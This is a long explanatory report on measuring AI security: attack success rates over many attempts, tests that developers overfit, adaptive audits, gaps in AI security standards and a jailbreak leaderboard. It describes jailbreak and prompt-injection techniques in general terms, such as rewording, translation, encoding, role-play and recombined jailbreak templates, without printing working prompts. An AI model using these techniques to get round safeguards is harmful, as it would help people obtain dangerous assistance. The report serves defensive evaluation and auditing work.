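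Correlation between an attacker's tries usually helps the defender. Suppose an attack always works on three of a system's 1,000 tasks and never on the rest, so its average success rate is 0.3%. An attacker who repeats it 1,000 times on one randomly chosen task still has only a 0.3% chance of success, whereas 1,000 independent tries at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. However, an attacker who can move from task to task will find one of the three.

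Real results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some attacks or tasks were much harder than others, so the easy successes came early.

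In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this kind of growth. They ran three automated jailbreak methods with 159 harmful requests on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both well behind the current frontier. They used 100 tries per request to estimate what share of the requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

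The obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate into the formula, missed the true figure by an average of 12 percentage points and never overestimated the risk. A request that fails all 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. Feng and colleagues instead estimated how success rates vary across requests, allowing for rates that are low but not zero, and cut the average error to 1.7 points.

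In their model, once the number of attempts is fairly large, each tenfold increase multiplies the share of requests for which no attack has succeeded by a constant factor. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from 66% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56. If the pattern continued, the share would be about 21% after 1,000 attempts, and attacks would have succeeded on the other 79%. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, but it shows how a defender can do much better than the formula for independent attempts predicts and still fail on most requests.

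Single-attempt scores can also misrank attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth. A customer therefore needs success rates for several numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's gave these rates.

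### Attackers choose their inputs

The tests must also be representative, but for security it is hard to say of what. A company can sample ordinary emails to learn how its assistant handles them, but that sample doesn't represent attacks, because an attacker sends the email most likely to work.

Suppose an assistant fails only on one unusual format, which makes up one in 10,000 messages. A random sample of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of missing it, and the company would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%. That bound applies to ordinary messages, so an attacker who discovers the format still succeeds every time.

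Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, by two measures of textual similarity. Most real queries aren't attacks, so this doesn't show that the test prompts are poor stand-ins for attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

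Results can also differ greatly between uses of the same model. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th. A customer who relied on the coding result would have greatly underestimated the risk of connecting the model to a desktop.

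A pass rate also depends on the kind of attack tested. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that one version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material such as emails and web pages. The probability of a breach at a customer's company also depends on who attacks, how often, and what the model has access to, so neither figure measures it.

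In June 2026, about 6,000 attempts failed in a public prompt-injection challenge. Treating them as independent tests gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. This bound applies only to similar attempts by similar people. As the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out, 6,000 failures do not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

### Systems and attacks change

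Each bound applies only to the version tested. Suppose a company runs 100 tests on each of ten successive versions and all 1,000 pass. Pooling the results gives a bound of 0.3%, but pooling is justified only if the changes between versions didn't affect the failure rate. If the latest version behaves differently, only its own 100 tests count, and the bound is 3%.

Some changes are outside the company's control. The supplier of the underlying model may update it, or someone may publish a new attack that works on an unchanged system. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend a new assessment at planned intervals and whenever the model, data, safeguards, deployment or known attacks change significantly. Each new assessment should identify which earlier conclusions may no longer hold. This approach is more useful than an annual date alone, because a new attack can make a conclusion out of date within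 a week.

### When passing becomes the goal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A company under pressure to raise its pass rate can fix the weakness behind the failures, fix only the cases in the test, or change the test. All three raise the pass rate, but only fixing the weakness makes the system much safer.

Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 attack prompts, or 5%. The engineers train it to refuse those 50 and run the same test again. It now passes all 1,000, so the formula gives a bound of 0.3%. But if the model has learned to refuse only those exact prompts, new attacks of the same kind will still succeed 5% of the time. The bound is wrong because the engineers used the test results to change the model, so the second run is not an independent sample. Testing 100 new prompts would almost certainly reveal the problem, since a model with a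 5% failure rate has only a 0.6% chance of passing them all.

Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm itself. Researchers have put requests in the past tense, translated them, encoded them or turned them into role-play, and so defeated models that had learned the wordings. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret, and that developers report results for familiar and new kinds of attack separately. A large gap between the two sets of results would suggest that the model has learned the test.

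A pass rate can be misleadingly high even if nobody trained the model on the test. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 3%, and releases one that passes all 100 tests. Each version has a 4.8% chance of passing them all. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 62%. The company can truthfully report 100 passes out of 100, but a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 versions will take the result as stronger evidence than it is.

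Secret tests can also become less reliable with repeated use. If a company submits version after version of its system to the same secret set and learns the score each time, it can gradually adapt the system to the set without seeing a prompt. Whoever runs the tests has to limit the number of submissions or keep writing new tests.

### Auditors who search for weaknesses

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by searching for weaknesses as an attacker would, using each result to choose the next test. But the tests are then neither random nor independent, so the simple bound no longer applies. Kaur suggests counting each whole campaign as one trial. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, that would count as one trial, and a second trial would require a different tester to start afresh.

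A failed attack campaign is good evidence that a system is acceptable only if the campaign would probably have succeeded against a weak one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failure shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine. Shifting the odds that far between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. If the campaign instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Testers can estimate how often a campaign breaks unsafe systems by attacking a model they know to be weak. Estimating how often it breaks acceptable systems is harder, because they need models they already know to be acceptable.

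Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a method for auditors who choose cases as they go and stop when they like. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that is reasonably common, at least 5% of the total in their experiments, and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. The audit tests two opposed hypotheses:

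- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a set number of cases, the auditor's search will settle on failure modes and keep selecting them.

Failing a security audit shows that a system has a weakness, but passing shows only that this particular audit didn't find one. The system may still have a failure mode that this auditor would never find.

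The evidence accumulates like winnings from bets. Suppose the threshold is 85% correct answers, and the auditor suspects that the system gets only 60% of chemistry questions right. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on every chemistry question. A right answer multiplies the stake by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67. If the system really gets 85% right, the stake stays the same on average, and if it does better, the stake tends to shrink. After eight right answers and six wrong ones, the auditor would hold about 22.

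The auditor announces a failure mode when the stake reaches 20. If the model's hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however the auditor chooses the cases and whenever they stop. An auditor who instead recalculates an ordinary p-value after every case, and can go on indefinitely, will eventually get a "significant" result even from a sound system.

Zhou and colleagues improved the basic bet in two ways. In one, the auditor keeps updating the suspected failure rate instead of fixing it at the start. In the other, the auditor spreads the stake over many possible starting points, because a search may take time to find anything.

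To test the auditor's hypothesis, the bets are reversed, so that right answers increase the stake. Betting begins only when the search budget has run out. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could do better than chance before then, because the auditor might still find a failure mode with the remaining cases. If the budget is 40 cases and the auditor bets that the system gets 95% right, the system needs at least 27 right answers, starting with the 40th case, to pass.

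The guarantee limits false conclusions about both hypotheses to 5%, but it doesn't ensure that the auditor finds anything. A weak auditor can pass a flawed system without breaking the guarantee, because it is true that this auditor did not settle on a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit, provided that the auditor is sure to converge on a failure mode whenever one exists. Real audits have limited budgets, so the hypotheses may not be exact opposites in practice.

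The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a system's right and wrong answers. The threshold was 85%. In the most severe version, the system got 25–40% of chemistry questions right, and in the mildest, 60–77%. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and each setting was simulated 100 times. The adaptive auditor, which learned from each answer where the system was weak, detected the failure mode much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, which frequently passed the flawed systems. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15–25 questions.

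The second experiment used real results from a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. At a threshold of 83%, the system as a whole would pass, although 11 categories fell short. The adaptive auditor did not know the categories but still picked cases mainly from the weak ones. The version with both improvements detected the problem most often and needed the fewest cases, apart from an auditor who knew some of the weak categories in advance.

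These experiments involve ordinary errors and no attacker. A single prompt-injection trick is likely to make up far less than 5% of a system's inputs, so a system could satisfy the model's hypothesis and still fail every time the trick is used. The method is better at exposing common weaknesses than at ruling out rare ones. Twenty well-chosen cases can prove that a system has a serious weakness, but 20 passes on random cases are still consistent with a failure rate of 14%.

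### What a testable claim specifies

The claim "Our assistant is secure against prompt injection" is too vague to test. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is more careful, stating that Anthropic had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". To weigh that statement, a reader still needs to know how skilled the testers were, how many independent attempts they made, and what they counted as critical. Disclosures often omit such details. Kaur examined nine disclosures about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

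Besides the system, behaviour, conditions and threshold, Owotogbe and colleagues want a robustness claim to include where the system will run, how testers will measure the result, and what the auditors assumed or left out and why. The auditors should set the threshold before anyone sees the scores. If the system depends on another company's model that the auditors cannot inspect, they should explain how this limits their conclusion.

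These items belong to a set of 44 requirements for robustness audits. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 of them from 74 studies and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the researchers' standard for strong support. The researchers added the 44th, on outside suppliers, after two respondents raised the issue, so nobody has rated it. Only about 8% of the people invited responded, and some requirements, such as defining an audit's scope, are easy to agree with. The survey shows that the requirements seem sensible to people in the field, but nobody has tested whether audits that follow them find more weaknesses.

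A testable claim about the email assistant might be: "When version 4.2 runs with its current mail filter and can access the mailbox but not payments, it sends a file to an outsider in at most 1% of attack campaigns. In each campaign, an attacker who knows the product but cannot see its replies sends up to 100 emails."

An auditor could test this with 299 independent campaigns. If all of them failed, the upper bound would be just under 1%. The emails within a campaign don't have to be independent, because the auditor counts each campaign once. The test would take up to 29,900 emails, and the result would cover only attackers like the testers, not someone who sends 1,000 emails or hides instructions in a calendar invitation. The company would also have to show that the result still applied to version 4.3.

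## Audit standards compared with known threats to AI

Security audits rarely test a claim that specific, because auditors test what their standard requires. If the standard omits a threat, or covers it too vaguely to test, a company can comply fully and still be easy to attack. Researchers have looked for such gaps by reading standards line by line and asking what could go wrong at an organisation that followed them exactly.

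### Security problems that survive full compliance

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Compliance Cautions*, using three conventional US standards that cover federal tax data, card payments and the electric grid. Six researchers looked for rules that could leave an organisation insecure if it followed them as written. They found 148 issues, including poorly defined time windows and unclear divisions of responsibility. Four compliance experts assessed 49 of these issues, confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three.

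All four experts had seen auditors use compliance documents as checklists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many security guidelines, insists that it never meant them to be used that way, and some may object that nobody should read a standard this literally. The experts earned their living from compliance, so they had little reason to exaggerate the faults. However, they saw only a third of the issues, and the researchers had given priority to the most serious ones.

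### The same method applied to AI

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, used this method on three documents about AI:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on governing, identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI
- the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator
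- the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a European Union self-assessment list

Five researchers read each document independently and logged every recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They discarded any concern they couldn't all agree on. This left 136 concerns, of which 78 were about NIST's framework, 30 about the ICO toolkit and 28 about ALTAI.

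Many of the concerns are about vague wording. NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to "regular tracking" without specifying how often. ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection but doesn't define what qualifies. An auditor can't easily fail a company on requirements like these, because the company can supply its own definition.

The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.88 for NIST's framework, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI, all above the usual standard of 0.8. These figures show only that the researchers tended to flag the same things, not that they were right, because people with similar training can make the same mistakes.

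Four outside experts reviewed a selection of the concerns, weighted towards the serious ones, in sessions that averaged 65 minutes. The researchers kept a reviewed concern if at least three of the four experts accepted it. They excluded 12, nine of them about NIST's framework. One excluded concern was that the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer was too vague to enforce. The experts pointed out that a company can document each consultation, which gives an auditor something to inspect.

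### One concern, from score to percentage

Madhavan and colleagues gave each concern a risk score:

risk score = probability × severity

Probability runs from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent), and severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic).

One of the researchers' concerns is that the ICO toolkit suggests mapping where data flows but doesn't require it. A company that hasn't done this might forget a copy of its training data on a poorly protected server, where an intruder could steal or tamper with it. If the researchers rated this as likely (4) and the damage as critical (3), the risk score would be 4 × 3 = 12, out of a maximum of 20.

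The two ratings also place the concern in one of four levels: low, medium, high or extremely high. A likely problem with critical damage is high. The levels then determine the Compliance-Security Gap Percentage:

gap percentage = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100

The data-mapping concern adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction. Because the ICO toolkit has 30 concerns, moving one from medium to high raises the gap by 3.3 percentage points.

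Such a move can depend on a small difference in judgement. If the researchers had rated the damage moderate (2), the risk score would be 8. The level would then be high under the main text's rule for likely, moderate concerns, but medium under the risk table in the appendix.

### What the 69% and 80% measure

The paper reports a gap of 69.23% for NIST's framework, 75.00% for ALTAI and 80.00% for the ICO toolkit. Its abstract describes the NIST figure as the share of identified risks that the framework leaves unaddressed, and the ICO figure as the share of the toolkit's high-risk concerns that remain unresolved, but neither description matches the formula.

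By the formula, 69.23% means that the researchers rated 54 of their 78 concerns about NIST's framework as high or extremely high. For the ICO toolkit, 80.00% means 24 of 30. The calculation leaves out threats that a framework handles well, so the figures can't show what proportion of threats it misses. A framework with one serious fault and no others would score 100%, while one with 500 serious faults and 500 lesser ones would score 50%.

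The team's own workshop slides, *Security-First AI Governance* (2025), repeat the misreading, concluding that "60–80% of high-risk AI vulnerabilities remain unaddressed". The slides also state that 55 AI security breaches in 2023 involved compliant systems. The paper uses the same number for a rise in AI-related security breaches but doesn't mention compliance, and the title of the article it cites refers only to "55 AI Incidents".

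The reported percentages also disagree with the paper's own counts of concerns at each level:

| Framework | All concerns | High or extremely high | Gap from these counts | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |

Elsewhere the paper puts NIST's gap at 56.41%, and one of its tables swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. The two conflicting rules for rating a concern may explain some of these inconsistencies. The three frameworks would need five, four and five more high-rated concerns respectively to match the reported percentages, about what one would expect if a few concerns in each were likely but moderate. The counts put all three frameworks within three percentage points of one another, so the ICO toolkit no longer looks much worse than the other two.

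Another headline result, that ALTAI is the most exposed to attack, rests on an index that is a very limited measure of exposure. ALTAI has an "Attack Vector Potential Index" of 0.51, compared with 0.29 for NIST's framework and 0.30 for the ICO toolkit. The researchers sorted the concerns by cause, such as ambiguous wording or missing instructions. The index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by that cause's share of the total risk score and adds up the results, so it measures how far the concerns have one cause in common. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns involve missing instructions. Ignoring the risk scores and adding the squares of each cause's share of the concerns gives the same three values to two decimal places. A framework with one trivial fault would get the maximum score of 1.

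### How far the list of concerns can be trusted

The concerns are more useful than the percentages, but they are still opinions about documents. The same five people decided what counted as a concern and how serious it was, and they did not attack any systems. According to the slides, the results reflect "design-stage risks, not deployment audits". Longer, more detailed documents also contain more to criticise, which may be one reason NIST's framework has the most concerns.

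The researchers also took a broad view of security. Their concerns about ALTAI include doctors relying too heavily on AI and users not knowing whether they are talking to a machine. The paper's examples include an unfair exam-grading algorithm and a biased hiring tool, neither of which involved an attacker. Several others, including a 2015 data breach at the insurer Anthem and a 2017 leak at Cloudflare, predate all three frameworks. They show that vague rules could be dangerous, but not that an organisation following these frameworks came to harm.

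A more basic objection, which Madhavan and colleagues accept, is that none of the three is a security standard. They write that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were designed to protect rights or promote trustworthy AI. They criticise organisations for using the frameworks as security guides, and don't accuse the frameworks of failing at their original purposes. The ICO's guidance for auditing AI has a similar emphasis. The ICO's *Information security and integrity* calls for a thorough assessment of security risks before a company deploys a system, and presents the danger partly as a breach of data protection law.

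NIST's framework is somewhat more closely connected to security, since it lists "secure and resilient" among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Companies have also had legal reasons to follow it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised both it and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, though the state replaced that law in 2026.

The study covers the 2023 version of the framework. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with twelve areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions, and it is now revising the framework. Some of the 78 concerns may therefore be out of date. But the new actions are still voluntary, like the rest of the framework.

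These criticisms don't affect the study's main point, which doesn't depend on the scores. A company can follow a document that leaves its key terms undefined and still have weak security. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. All three call for organisations to assess risks but don't prescribe how, and the paper found that ISO/IEC 42001 lacked a mature set of controls matched to specific AI threats.

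### Policies, tests and required results

Newer documents are more specific about security. Most of them mention the main threats to AI, so the more useful comparison is what they make a company do about each one. For prompt injection, a standard could set any of these requirements:

- **A policy or safeguard:** the company must have rules for handling untrusted text, or a filter that screens it.
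- **A test:** the company must attack its assistant with prompt injections before each release.
- **A test with a required result:** the attacks must succeed in no more than 1% of campaigns of a stated kind.

An assistant that obeys one malicious email in three could meet the first two requirements. It would fail only the third.

Driouich and colleagues make a related distinction in their list of ways to fall short of the AI Act. One gap is failing to run adversarial tests. Another is measuring performance without a fixed acceptance threshold, and "better than baseline" doesn't count as a threshold. However, they list the missing threshold under accuracy. The gaps they list under robustness are undefined properties and missing tests, so a company that ran attacks without deciding in advance what would count as failure might avoid both.

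The table shows what three newer documents call for. NIST's is an early draft that covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, but does not yet cover chatbots or agents.

| Threat | Cloud Security Alliance | ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) | NIST (2026), draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Test and safeguards | General security test; safeguards | Not yet covered |
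| Data poisoning | Test | Records and data checks; general security test | Proposed safeguards |
| Model theft | Test and safeguards | Safeguards; specific test only recommended | Proposed safeguards |
| Agents' access to tools | Boundaries and test | Minimum permissions | Not yet covered |

None of the three sets a required result for any of these threats.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

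The auditing guidelines for model providers are based on the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as foundations that more detailed schemes put into operation. One of these schemes, STAR for AI, uses the matrix. Under ISO/IEC 42001's control on verification and validation, by contrast, an organisation must define and document its own measures.

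The matrix's guidelines have the strictest testing requirements of the three documents. They list evasion, extraction (stealing a model or its data by querying it), poisoning and misuse among the adversarial tests that auditors should look for. For prompt attacks, auditors also check that the company regularly brings in red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. These attacks must include some in other languages and in media other than text. The company must then use the findings to improve its controls on inputs.

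The matrix requires security boundaries for agents. If a model can plan actions or call other software, the auditor inspects the safeguards that restrict it and the documents that describe its limits. A separate control on outputs calls for red teams to look for "excessive agency", where a model can do more than its task requires. For example, an email assistant that only drafts replies doesn't need permission to delete messages.

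One control comes close to requiring a result, because it requires a testing strategy that includes "criteria for acceptance" of new systems and versions. An auditor could ask what attack success rate would stop a release and check whether the company had followed its own rule. But the company chooses the criteria, so a developer that accepts a 30% attack success rate could satisfy the auditor as easily as one that accepts 1%, unless the auditor judges 30% unreasonable. Auditors have room to do this because the guidelines call for professional judgement.

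### The European standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published its baseline requirements for AI security in December 2025. They contain 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. Each principle has detailed provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. In an audit, a company can ignore a recommendation and still conform.

As part of a security assessment, developers must test every model and system they release, and companies that build on a released model must evaluate it again. But the standard doesn't specify which attacks to try, and it only recommends using independent testers. It names prompt injection only in its introduction, although its definition of an adversarial attack is broad enough to include it. A company that tested its assistant for ordinary software flaws but not for prompt injection could argue that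 it had done the required test.

The standard requires developers who use public training data to document where it came from, since they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. These records let developers check whether a source later reported as poisoned was in the training set, but they don't prevent an attack. Developers must also check and clean data and inputs. The recommendation on threat analysis explicitly mentions poisoning.

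To guard against model theft, developers must put "proportionate" protections around confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If outside customers can query the model through an application programming interface (API), the developer must also limit attacks through it, for instance by restricting how often each customer can use it. Developers are advised, but not required, to test whether someone could reconstruct secret parts of the model from its answers.

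The provision on access to other systems allows an AI system only the permissions it needs to function and requires the company to assess the risks of granting them. This can reduce the damage from a prompt injection even if the model always follows the injected instructions. An auditor can also check the limit directly by comparing the permissions an assistant has with those its tasks require.

The strongest-sounding provision requires developers and operators to design and implement AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". This requires an outcome, but the standard doesn't say how to measure success. Suppose the company behind our email assistant trains its staff, analyses the threats, limits permissions and pays for a security test, in which one in three prompt injections succeeds. One auditor might decide that the system doesn't withstand attacks, while another might accept that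 the company designed it to, noting that the standard lets operators choose controls according to their cost and the company's risk tolerance.

The company would have to tell users about threats it couldn't resolve. That warning could be more useful to a customer than the certificate, but it could go out of date because the standard only recommends new security tests after major updates.

### Standards still being written

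NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI through "overlays", which select controls for a particular use and explain how to apply them. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

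NIST has so far published only a concept paper for its series of AI overlays and a January 2026 outline of the overlay for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. The October update to the project page doesn't list the drafts.

The outline uses two example systems, one that predicts when machines will need repair and one that screens job applicants. It proposes controls that would help against poisoning, such as tracking where components come from and accepting inputs only from trusted sources. It includes a control against theft, meant to stop data from leaving the network. It also proposes adding penetration testing.

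The outline shows the changes NIST intends to make to 11 sample controls. All 11 would get new explanatory text about AI, and one would also get a recommended setting. None would get a new requirement. If the final overlays follow this pattern, auditors will have better advice on how to apply familiar controls to AI, but the requirements will be much the same as before.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. These could matter more to companies than ETSI's, because the law presumes that a provider meets the Act's requirements if it follows a standard the EU has officially cited for them. ETSI's standard doesn't appear to have this status. Its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that it supports. Article 15 of the Act names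 poisoning and manipulated inputs but sets no numerical requirement, so the CEN and CENELEC standards are the most obvious place for one. Until they are final, companies have no settled European rule on whether any of the four threats calls for a policy, a test or a result.

The tools that agents use are another gap. Many agents connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found no security certification requirements for MCP servers, which provide these tools, although researchers had documented critical vulnerabilities in them. A company can restrict its agent's permissions, as ETSI requires, and still connect it to an unaudited tool.

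### Whether a standard should set a number

There are good reasons for a standard to leave out a numerical threshold. Any measurement of robustness depends on the attacks used, and Talluri (2026), in a review of the research in *AUTO-ART*, found that measured robustness often falls when testers use stronger ones. A standard can take years to revise, while attackers can change their methods in a week. The stakes also vary, so a 1% attack success rate may be tolerable for a chatbot that recommends films but unacceptable for an agent that can make payments.

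If a standard requires testing but sets no required result, an auditor has little basis for failing a company that tests diligently and keeps getting bad results. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that standards must define adequate protection for each component in its context. It calls for measurable specifications that keep up with changing threats.

A standard could require each company to commit in advance to a testable claim, including a maximum attack success rate, without setting the same maximum for everyone. The company would then have independent testers check the claim and give customers both the limit and the result. The Cloud Security Alliance's acceptance criteria already provide a place for the limit. A company could still choose a lenient limit, but its customers would see it before they connected the assistant to their email.

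## Attack tests on AI models

Standards rarely limit how many attacks may succeed, but outsiders can attack a model and count the successes. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested four leading models this way and launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. The testers tried to jailbreak each model by sending it messages directly. They gave it no mailbox or other tools, so the results are of little use for judging resistance to prompt injection.

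### Four models and 1,500 attacks

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. They tried to get the models to help with five kinds of harm: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team ran 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together by hand.

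Each combination is a template that can be used with any harmful request. Timm and colleagues call it a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five domains. "Universal" therefore means reusable within a domain, and most of the universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain.

The full set had 360 harmful requests, 72 per domain. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were more general and openly harmful. Running every attack on every request would have taken over two million responses, so the team used three stages:

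1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to succeed on 12.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 and had to reach 75%.

This shortcut loses few universal jailbreaks. An attack with a long-run score of exactly 75% has a 97% chance of clearing the first stage.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
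|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

If withstanding an attack means that the attack wasn't universal, Google could truthfully say that Gemini withstood 98% of the random attacks. Against the expert's attacks, the same pass rate would be 54%. The success rates of random and expert attacks had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain with Grok or Gemini. Random testing was therefore a good guide to the domains where these models were weakest, but it greatly understated how often an expert's attacks would succeed.

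In the first stage, the two strongest models ran with less reasoning than the other two. This generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, so they did not get an easier test.

The team also tested some earlier versions and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. Ten of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.3 were universal in biology, compared with none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, though, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal attacks as Grok 4.3, or more.

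### How the testers judged success

Three automated judges, all running on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response. One assessed how fully the response complied, another whether it addressed the attacker's actual request, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful on a request only if the response's scores met all three judges' thresholds.

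To check the judges, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses themselves. The judges agreed with them on 89% of the responses, but counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These are the rates after the team rechecked the 84 responses on which people and judges had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Before this review, the two error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. Because the team did not recheck the responses on which people and judges had agreed, the review could only improve the judges' measured accuracy.

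The missed successes matter because the threshold for a universal jailbreak is high. If the judges miss 23.6% of successes, an attack that works on every request will score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology they missed 33%, so a perfect attack would score about 67% and usually fall short. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the full explanation, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold in biology. The judges probably miss some kinds of harmful answer much more often than others.

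Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the clean results of Claude and GPT. The team labelled 100 randomly chosen responses from each of two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after review counted no successful jailbreaks. Still, 100 clean responses from a model are consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, and the team didn't check Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol this way.

Neither the judges nor the people checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Timm and colleagues cite research that found jailbroken frontier models keep their abilities, but their own counts measure how often safeguards failed, not how much closer an attacker would have come to a working weapon.

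### A standard that works in one direction

FAR.AI published the results with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, no attack that someone can easily find by recombining the 67 building blocks should reliably get dangerous help from a model. Unlike the standards from ETSI, NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, it sets a required result.

A model that fails the Minimal Standard has a real weakness. The attacks are cheap and mostly public, and two competing models resisted all 1,500 of them. The judges' mistakes are very unlikely to cause a false failure, because an attack that never worked would score about 2%, or 8% in chemistry, where false alarms were most common, far below the 75% threshold.

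Passing is much weaker evidence, since an attacker can use methods that the standard leaves out. FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which the attacker fixes in advance. It excluded adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the target's behavior, because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, which in this test were Claude and GPT.

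The 75% threshold also excludes attacks that would be enough for many criminals. An attack that works on 70% of requests doesn't count as universal, and neither does one that works perfectly on a single dangerous question.

A model could pass an attack test by refusing every request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that guards against this. It scores models on refusing harmful requests, including those that use common adversarial techniques, and on answering harmless ones.

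### How many jailbreaks the test could have missed

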